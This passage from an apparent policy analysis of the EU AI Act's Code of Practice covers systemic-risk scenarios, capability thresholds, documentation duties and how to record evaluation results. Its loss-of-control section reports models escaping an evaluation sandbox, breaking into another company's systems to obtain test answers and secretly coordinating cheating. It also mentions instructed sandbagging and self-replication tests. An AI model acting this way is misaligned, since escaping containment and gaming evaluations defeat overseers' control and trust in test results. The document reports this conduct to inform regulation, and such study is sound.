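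Providers should also write separate scenarios for biological and nuclear weapons, and for different actors within each, rather than a single CBRN scenario. Musheno considers nuclear weapons by far the most difficult of the domains he covers, because a model cannot supply enriched uranium, specialised facilities or state authority. A state with scientists and a civilian nuclear programme already has many of the prerequisites, and might gain much more from technical help than an individual would.

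### Cyber offence

The strongest recent measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated attack on Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. It told each model to gain administrative control of the research systems, without hints or human help.

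Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median figures of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be high for a task this difficult.

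Progress over the year was fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by Irregular, tested the model on real, current software and hardware instead of a simulated company. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed most of the medium challenges, so its perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't mean it can break into every system.

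Zero Energy also measured only some levels of capability. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started in much the same position as an attacker already inside the network. The network had automated protection but no security staff, AISI had switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

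AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is compatible with Haigh's warning, because the models might do more with better tools or a larger budget, while a real company might have defences that the simulation lacked. The shortage of skilled staff no longer seems to be much of an obstacle for an attacker who has a foothold, a copy of the model without safeguards and an unmonitored target.

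The evidence on industrial equipment is much weaker. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's separate simulation for it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result doesn't show how well it would have handled the industrial part. A provider assessing the danger to power grids would need a test that reaches the industrial equipment.

### Biological harm

Models do very well on written biology tests, but producing a pathogen also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the practical work. The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers,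 which normally block dangerous requests.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. The judges did not know who had used a model. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome.

This trial found no significant benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with models runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times it. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate would require roughly 250 to 300 people in each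 group. If the threshold were twice the usual success rate, for example, a provider could not cite this trial as proof that its model falls below it.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis combining all the tasks, success was about 1.4 times as likely with a model, although the plausible range again included no benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

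AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a much larger effect on written plans. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. Together, the two studies suggest that models helped much more with planning than with carrying out the plan. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a manual technique.

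The results apply to novices using models from mid-2025. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Trained scientists may benefit in quite different ways, which a trial with novices cannot measure. CSIS describes a study from August 2026 in which experts used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of nearly 300 designs were viable.

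### Harmful manipulation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well models and people persuade others, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. Participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

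The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. On average, they moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice against the AI, they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than it did.

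The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to the debaters' speed and message length. Without limits, a model replied almost immediately with about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

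The last experiment measured actions as well as opinions. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the fundraisers' increase of 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision to donate after four and a half months.

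Raising money for a children's charity uses some of the same skills as harmful manipulation. The experiments show that a model can replace skilled persuaders in written conversation, so the cost of hiring them is no longer an obstacle. The participants were paid to take part, so the experiments don't show that a foreign state could get millions of voters to talk to its chatbot for 14 minutes. The effect faded over time, which suggests that a short campaign just before a vote would be more worrying than a single conversation a year earlier.

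### Loss of control

For loss of control, the actor is the model itself, and tests usually measure the skills it would need to act without human help. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on simplified tasks in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The best models also completed more than 40% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

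These figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do. In the more recent Zero Energy results, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of autonomy, working towards one goal for a median of 42.6 hours without human help. But running time is a poor measure of difficulty, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the more capable attacker even though it finished sooner.

A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try to. AISI found that models could deliberately underperform in tests when told to, but had no evidence of models doing this, or copying themselves, of their own accord. Propensity therefore matters at least as much as capability for this risk, and it is harder to test because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

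An incident in July 2026 is evidence of both. CSIS recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the test answers. By one account, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating some weeks earlier. OpenAI closed the gaps and resumed training, but the models re-established their communication channel within days.

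The incident had no control group and gives no failure rate, so it can't replace a test, but it happened on real systems that nobody had designed to be broken into. The models were pursuing a goal that people had set, and no one has shown that they resisted being shut down. Even so, the incident is a clear example of people failing to direct models reliably, which is part of the Code's definition of loss of control.

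### Setting a threshold

After describing the path to harm, a signatory must decide what level of capability would require further safeguards. For each of the four specified risks, the Code requires measurable "systemic risk tiers" defined in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also state in general terms which safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far.

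For the criminal group with a foothold in a power company's network, a provider could measure how often the model gains administrative control of a well-protected test network without human help and with the model's safeguards switched off. If the attacker can retry unnoticed, the tier should be set at a success rate much lower than 50%, because an attacker who can try ten times with a 10% chance each time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A higher tier is easier to justify if one failed attempt would alert the defenders.

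The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing, safeguards that fail, and capabilities that improve after the assessment. Events in 2026 support a wide margin. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year and that progress still exceeded them. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A tier based only on completing that test would have given no warning before Astra succeeded. Partial results, such as the number of steps completed, would be more useful.

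Developers already set their own thresholds. According to CursDeGuvernare, OpenAI has judged that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and AISI's findings support that judgement. If Critical is still the highest level on OpenAI's scale, the company would need to define a higher one to follow the Code, because there must always be a tier that its models have not reached.

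A signatory may release a model that reaches a tier if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, delay or withdraw the model. The safeguards don't lower the model's tier if that tier is based on capability.

### Sorting secure coding and legal summaries

A particular capability may matter because it shows that a model is among the most advanced, because it removes an obstacle to harm, or because errors would spread if many people relied on it.

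| Question | Secure code for critical systems | Summaries of legal histories |
|---|---|---|
| Does it show rank? | Yes, especially on large and unfamiliar programs | Only when the record is very long or contradictory |
| Does it remove an obstacle to harm? | Yes, through the related skill of finding vulnerabilities | Hardly |
| Would errors spread through reliance? | Yes, because one program can serve millions of people | Yes, because many lawyers and courts may use the same model |

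Secure coding overlaps with cyber offence because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS. Knowing about those vulnerabilities would have helped attackers as well as defenders. A provider can't easily remove a model's ability to help attackers without also making it less useful to defenders, which is why CSIS favours giving defenders early access over restricting such models too heavily.

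Secure coding and offensive skills overlap only partly. A model may write careful new code but be poor at attacking existing systems, or the reverse. When a model scores high for secure coding, the provider should also test its offensive skills, because the score can't replace those tests.

Legal summarising does not fit any of the four specified risks well. It matters because people rely on the summaries, which can affect fundamental rights such as the right to a fair trial. The Code allows for this kind of risk, since its listed sources of risk include hallucination, unreliable performance, the number of users and the use of a model for tasks beyond its abilities.

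The risk from invented rulings may be specific to high-impact capabilities. Better models probably invent fewer rulings, but people may also check them less often, so the harm can increase even as accuracy improves. Suppose an older model invents a ruling in one summary in 100, and lawyers catch 95% of these errors. Out of 100,000 summaries, 50 false rulings get through. If a newer model makes a tenth as many errors but lawyers catch only 20% of them, 80 get through. These numbers are hypothetical, and a provider would need to measure how often lawyers check.

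### A short list or a broad one

The Code's drafters and commentators disagree about how much weight to give risks outside the four specified ones. The experts who led the drafting argue for a narrow scope in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, because the core of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They want the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to such risks.

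There are good practical reasons to focus on the most severe risks. A large cyberattack or an engineered pathogen could cause sudden and irreversible damage, and the provider may be the only organisation able to test for the danger before release. The AI Office has few specialists, and the drafters wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. If providers must write long assessments of every social problem a model might contribute to, both they and the AI Office will have less time for the most severe risks.

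Supporters of a broad list can also point to the text. The Act's definition mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the Code gives discrimination, privacy, mental health and democratic processes as examples for signatories to consider. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers must always assess the four risks and are also expected to identify others affecting public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) presents the four as categories needing particular attention within that wider process.

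*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also takes the broad approach. It reports a survey of 76 experts, including specialists in democratic processes and in discrimination and bias, on 27 ways of reducing systemic risks. Three stood out: sharing reports of safety incidents, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. All three would work for bias as well as cyberattacks, so a broad list of risks would not necessarily need a completely separate set of safeguards. But the survey measured expert opinion, so it cannot establish that bias meets the Act's definition of systemic risk.

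The persuasion experiments complicate the argument for a narrow list. Harmful manipulation is one of the four specified risks, yet the models' advantage over experts seems to come from writing a lot very quickly, which older and weaker models can also do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only leading models, so their results don't show how far behind a weaker one would be. If the gap is small, manipulation is hardly more specific to the most advanced models than bias is. A popular assistant could also harm democracy without manipulating anyone, by mistakenly giving voters many false claims, which people seem to be poor at noticing.

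The current Code is a compromise. A signatory must consider the broad list, but a risk outside the four counts as systemic only if it meets every part of the Act's definition. Other features, such as speed, irreversibility and dependence on a model's reach, can support the case but can't make up for a missing part. If capability tiers don't suit such a risk, the signatory may use other criteria. For bias, it might set a maximum difference in error rates between groups of people.

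This seems a reasonable way to divide the work if signatories take the first step seriously. The four specified risks justify the most expensive testing. For bias or false legal summaries, a provider should at least compare its new model with an older one, including how people use each, before concluding that the risk is not specific to advanced models. If the older model is just as harmful, Article 55 is probably the wrong way to address the harm. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover some of these harms in fields such as lending and education, but they don't apply yet. Even when they do, they probably won't cover a lawyer who uses a general chatbot to summarise a case.

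## What must be documented, for whom and by when

A provider has to record its findings in several documents because different readers need different information. Article 53 requires providers to write technical documentation for the authorities, information for the companies that build on their models ("downstream providers"), and a public summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice adds a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report. The Code also includes a Model Documentation Form for much of the Article 53 material.

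The table follows the order in which a provider would normally finish these documents. "Release" means first making the model available in the Union.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Content on capabilities and limits | Due | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Signatories with systemic-risk models | AI Office | Capability tiers and forecasts of when models will exceed them | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release | After material changes; review at least every 12 months |
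| Technical file, Annex XI, Section 1 | All providers except exempt open-source ones | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Testing process and evaluation results | At release | Throughout the model's lifecycle |
| Technical file, Annex XI, Section 2 | Providers of systemic-risk models | The same | Evaluation strategies, results and limitations | At release | Throughout the lifecycle |
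| Downstream information, Annex XII | All providers except exempt open-source ones | Companies building on the model | Enough for a good understanding of both | At release; under the Code, answers to further questions within 14 days | Throughout the lifecycle |
| Model Documentation Form | Signatories that choose to use it | Varies by item | Intended or restricted uses, but no test results | At release | When the information changes |
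| Model Report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | AI Office | Capabilities, evaluations and reasons for accepting the risk | Before release | Kept up to date |
| Training-content summary | All providers | The public | None required | For every model on the market | As the AI Office's template specifies |

### The Safety and Security Framework

The Framework describes how a company assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires a signatory to confirm its Framework by both deadlines in the table and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

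In the earlier example of a 70-day training run, the provider had to notify the Commission by day 14. If it did so on that day, it would have to confirm its Framework by day 42, and the AI Office would have a copy about three weeks before training ended.

Besides the risk tiers, the Framework must set out when the company will run lighter tests during development, for example whenever training compute doubles or before it gives a new group of users access. Forecasts of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far can be date ranges or probability distributions, but the company must give its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also describe any process by which governments or other outsiders influence its decision to release a model.

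The Framework must make clear who is responsible for all this. The European Commission's 2026 study of the Code distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

The signatory must review the Framework every 12 months after releasing the model, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. The review covers whether the signatory's processes suit its models now and over the next year, and whether it has followed those processes. The signatory must record any departures from them and explain why they happened. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. These records would help the AI Office notice, for instance, that a signatory had raised the threshold for a tier shortly before its new model would have reached it.

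Companies writing their first Framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and based it mainly on the Code.

### The technical file

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to keep an up-to-date technical file that covers how they trained and tested the model and "the results of its evaluation" (European Commission, *Article 53*). Annex XI sets the minimum contents. The Commission says the file covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption.

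Section 2 of the annex applies only to models with systemic risk and requires the provider to also document its evaluation strategies, results and limitations. This complements the duty to test under Article 55, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. That article requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and documented adversarial testing. A table of benchmark scores would therefore not be enough, because the provider also has to explain how it tested the model.

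The provider keeps the technical file and supplies it when the AI Office asks. National authorities send their requests through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk system that another company built on the model.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release. If a court later finds an invented ruling in a model's legal summary, an old version may show what the provider knew about that problem at the time. The Commission treats later updates by the same provider as part of the same model, so an update does not restart the ten years. If a provider replaces a version in the ninth year, it could therefore discard the old one about a year later.

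### What the form includes and leaves out

Signatories must record at least the information in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, though they can use another format. The form specifies whether each item is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, and the level of detail varies.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the AI Office would receive the number of parameters and the training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. National authorities would learn only that the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters and used compute on the order of 10^25 FLOP. Downstream providers would get the same parameter range and no compute figure.

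The parameter range gives less detail than the Act seems to require. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the minimum information for downstream providers. A company that receives only a range could reasonably object, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Companies that modify models need the missing compute figure to work out whether they have used more than a third of the original compute and so become providers themselves. Their best argument for getting it is probably that the Code lets downstream providers ask for additional information they need to comply with the Act.

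The form also has no field for evaluation results or for the limits of particular capabilities. The closest items are the model's intended uses (recommended length 200 words) and the kinds of systems it suits (up to 300 words). A provider may instead list restricted uses and unsuitable systems. An entry such as "programming assistance" doesn't show how often the model writes insecure code. Because Article 53(1)(a) expressly mentions evaluation results, a provider should attach them to the completed form.

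### Information for companies that build on the model

Under Article 53(1)(b), the information for downstream providers must enable them "to have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to comply with their own duties under the Act. It must also contain the elements in Annex XII.

Those elements are mostly practical and include the tasks the model is intended to perform, the acceptable use policy, the tools needed to integrate the model, the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include performance or known failures. A legal software company could learn from the required documentation that a model accepts 1,000 pages at once, but not whether it tends to overlook a ruling on page 600.

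A provider that supplies everything in Annex XII may still fall short of Article 53(1)(b), because it must also enable customers to have a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. That duty is vague, but it is the main legal basis for telling customers what a model does badly.

The provider must supply the basic information without waiting for a request. Under the Code's Transparency chapter, it must also answer a downstream provider's further questions if the downstream provider needs the answers to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product, or to comply with the Act. It must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

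Suppose the legal software company asks how often the model omits a ruling from a long case file. If the provider has measured this, it should normally share the result. If it hasn't, the Code doesn't clearly require a new test, but the provider should at least say that it has no figure. Otherwise the company might take the lack of a warning as evidence that the model is reliable.

### The Model Report

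The Model Report is the most detailed account of a systemic-risk model's capabilities. The signatory must complete the report before releasing the model, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it. One report can cover several models if the risk assessment of one can't be understood without the others. Smaller companies can give less detail.

The report starts with a general description of the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, and of how these differ from those of the company's other models. It must also explain how people have used the model and will probably use it, how its versions differ, and how the company intends it to behave. The account of intended behavior includes the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions it receives before a user's request.

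The signatory must then justify its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For instance, a provider might consider the risk to power grids acceptable because its model fails whenever it has to operate industrial equipment. Better tools for controlling that equipment could undermine this justification even if the model hadn't changed.

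For evaluations, the European Commission's chapter requires all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with:

- how the company ran and scored the tests, and what tasks they included
- how it elicited the model's capabilities, for example through prompts and tools
- comparisons with people where applicable, and between model versions and test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
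- the access and resources that internal and external testers had

The samples let the AI Office see what a test involved and whether the scoring made sense, but five are too few to reliably reveal uncommon failures. If a model fails 10% of tasks, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples shows a failure. If it fails 1%, the chance is 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the signatory must include particular runs if they materially affect the understanding of a risk.

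The signatory must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when testers bring out its full abilities. A report that gave only the risk with safeguards would make it hard to tell a weak model from a strong one with good filters.

Finally, the report must describe safeguards and their limitations, include available reports from external testers, and outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office can learn of upcoming changes from this outline, although the Code allows for these plans to change.

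After release, signatories have to keep collecting information from sources such as user feedback, incident reports and independent testers, partly to decide whether the report needs an update.

### The public summary of training content

Every provider, including providers of open-source models, must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template. For models released before 2 August 2025, the European Commission's guidelines let providers omit information about the training data that they cannot recover or that would be disproportionately difficult to recover, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

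The summary can suggest where a model might be weak. If the summary lists hardly any legal texts in Greek, a law firm in Athens has good reason to test the model carefully. But a model can perform badly even on material that was common in its training data, so the summary cannot replace a performance test. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing more of their model documentation, but does not require it.

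### No list of capabilities and no common scale

None of these duties specifies which capability categories every provider must cover or what scale to report them on. The four risks in the Code ensure that signatories examine certain dangerous capabilities, but they don't determine how finely to divide ordinary ones. If one provider reported separate results for writing new code, repairing old code and finding vulnerabilities, and another gave a single score for "coding", a customer could not compare the two.

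The Act goes further towards common measurements for compute and energy use. Article 53(5) lets the Commission specify methods for measuring certain items in Annex XI so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable", and the Model Documentation Form links this power to training compute and energy use. Until the Commission uses it, providers describe their own methods. The article highlights two items without limiting the power to them, so the Commission might be able to cover evaluation results too, but it is not clear from the wording that this was intended.

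A fixed list in the Act could soon be out of date, because models gain new abilities quickly and the best benchmarks of one year can be almost useless the next. In its guidelines, the European Commission also considers it infeasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, because models have such varied uses.

A short list that the Commission updated regularly would avoid much of this problem. Article 53(6) allows it to amend Annexes XI and XII by delegated act to reflect technological developments, so it could require results for a few common uses without new legislation. Providers could still add other categories. The requirement would add some work for smaller companies, but it seems justified for the most widely used models, whose customers otherwise have to repeat the same basic tests.

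For now, each provider has to choose its own categories and explain them well enough for a reader to know what each result covers.

### What open-source models lose

Providers of open-source models do not have to keep the technical file, supply the downstream information or, if they are outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative in the Union. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-content summary.

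The conditions require that anyone be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The European Commission also counts some indirect arrangements as payment, such as offering the model only on the provider's own website with paid advertising. Optional paid support is acceptable if the model works without it.

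An exempt provider doesn't have to prepare the full technical file, but it must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. According to the guidelines, the information about use must at least cover the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations.

All three exemptions end when a model carries systemic risk, even if its licence is open. Llama 3.1 405B is above the compute threshold, so Meta cannot rely on the exemptions unless it rebuts the presumption. DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold and may be exempt if its licence and published information meet the conditions. If the Commission designated DeepSeek-V3 as a systemic-risk model, DeepSeek would have to keep a technical file, provide information to downstream providers, appoint an EU representative and meet the Article 55 duties. Both models were on the market before August 2025, so their providers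 have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider may find it very difficult to reconstruct old tests after its model is designated as carrying systemic risk. A provider whose open-source model is close to the frontier should therefore keep its evaluation records from the start, even while exempt.

### Providers outside the Code

A provider that does not follow the Code must show that its own methods meet the Act's duties. It is not bound by the Code's deadlines, such as four weeks for the Framework and 14 days for answering a customer's question.

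The gap analysis the Commission suggests would compare the provider's documents with each of the Code's measures. If a company already publishes a long report with each model, the analysis might show that the report covers test results and safeguards but omits random samples and the conditions under which the risk would become unacceptable. The company could add the missing information or explain why another measure works equally well.

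A provider that does not follow the Code is unlikely to have much less paperwork. The European Commission expects all providers of systemic-risk models to report proactively, and it will typically also want those not following the Code to give details of changes made throughout a model's life.

Providers can also sign only part of the Code, but they then lose its benefits for the subjects they leave out. A company that signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the Transparency chapter could use the Code to show compliance with Article 55, but would have to show in another way that its technical file and downstream information were adequate. A company could also sign the Transparency chapter but not the Safety and Security chapter. Providers of models without systemic risk may adopt the safety commitments voluntarily.

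### Informing users and protecting secrets

A company that builds on a model needs to know where the model fails, but the same information could help an attacker or reveal a trade secret to a competitor. The Code deals with this mainly by giving different readers different levels of detail. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework and samples from evaluations, while downstream providers receive what they need to integrate the model and comply with the Act.

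Recipients of information from the Model Documentation Form must keep it confidential and protect it against cyberattacks. When the AI Office requests items from the form, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and ask only for what is strictly necessary.

Under the Code, outside testers also keep control over the publication of their findings, and the signatory must not retaliate against those who follow basic rules. Under its vulnerability disclosure policy, the signatory can delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, or longer only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

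The rules are less clear about dangerous information in documents for customers. Article 53(1)(b) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but doesn't mention details that could help someone cause harm. This usually matters little, because customers don't need those details. For example, a contractor that maintains software for a power grid doesn't need a working exploit, but does need to know how often the model's repairs introduce new flaws and under what conditions the provider tested this.

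Deciding what to disclose is harder when describing a limitation could help an attacker. Suppose a model's safeguards often fail when users write in a particular language. The contractor needs to know this so that it can add its own filter, but an attacker could use the same information to get past the safeguards. The Code has no specific rule for this case. A confidential warning to affected customers seems better than silence, because attackers may discover the weakness anyway and customers can't protect themselves against a problem they don't know about.

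Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding ordinary error rates. Disclosing how often a model's legal summaries include an invented ruling would reveal very little about how the company trained it, but could easily put off buyers. A provider that refuses to disclose such a figure should have to explain what secret the figure would reveal.

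## Recording performance and limits for one capability category

A provider can write one entry for each capability category it has chosen. A capability category is a group of related tasks about which the provider can make and test a single claim about performance and limits. Each entry needs ten fields. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires most of the information in these fields for evaluations relevant to systemic risk, usually in the Model Report, but doesn't organize it by capability.

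| Field | What to write | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that a test could disprove | A general description of capabilities, and measurable risk tiers |
| Tasks covered | The tasks, their source and the edition of the test | The tests and tasks |
| Model version and safeguards | The exact version, and which safeguards were on | The versions and how their safeguards differ |
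| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning | A description, using at least state-of-the-art methods |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, including how to treat cheating, refusals and broken runs | A description of the scoring, but no particular rule |
| Baseline | Results for people or an earlier model on the same tasks | Human baselines where applicable, and comparisons between versions |
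| Result with uncertainty | The score, the number of tasks and runs, and an interval | All relevant results; sample size and significance only as examples of rigour |
| Known failures | What goes wrong, how often and when | Random samples and any especially revealing runs |
| Conditions not tested | Languages, input lengths, tools or users left out | Differences from real use, as an example of how to show validity |
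| Lapse | Events after which nobody should rely on the claim | Required for the overall risk justification, not for each result |

The Code also requires internal validity (the result is accurate for the test itself), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed the same three standards for evaluations under the Act, along with portability, which the Code leaves out. The standards imply several fields for the record, though they don't prescribe any. A reader needs to know the model version, elicitation and scoring rule to reproduce a result, and which conditions the provider left out to judge its external validity.

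### The claim and the tasks

Nobody can disprove the claim that a model is "good at reading company accounts". A provider could instead claim that the model finds the operating profit in English annual reports of up to 200 pages at least 90% of the time. A customer could check that claim on its own reports.

The category must be narrow enough for one performance figure to describe it. If the model is right on 95% of typed reports and 25% of scanned ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives 60%, which misleads users of both. The provider should then split the category into typed and scanned reports.

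The choice of tasks can change a result even when the model stays the same. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again (METR, 2026). It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. An entry labelled only "METR time horizon" would not identify the suite used.

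METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example of how to word a claim, because it shows how uncertain the figure is and what would make the conclusion doubtful. It describes the model as a low-risk incremental improvement with a 50% time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes and a best estimate of 162 minutes. It also states the assumption that nothing critical to risk has changed in the model's affordances, architecture or training incentives.

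### Version, safeguards and elicitation

Under the Code, "model" includes the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions that many people use. The entry has to record whether the provider ran a test with safeguards, which shows customers what they will get, or one without, which gives a better idea of what someone who gets past the safeguards could do.

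The elicitation field should describe the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers. The choice of harness matters on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

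| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, were measured at different reasoning efforts and with different harnesses. The harness alone accounts for a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the other.

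Both scores are correct, but they serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, which a regulator also needs when deciding whether a model matches the most advanced ones. For risk assessment, the Code requires signatories' evaluations to match the tools and set-up they expect people to use, and the skill of the people who might misuse the model. An entry that gave only 62.7% would understate what Astra can do in its developer's own products.

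Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On the same harness, Astra's score was therefore about 8 times Sol's, rather than nearly 13 times.

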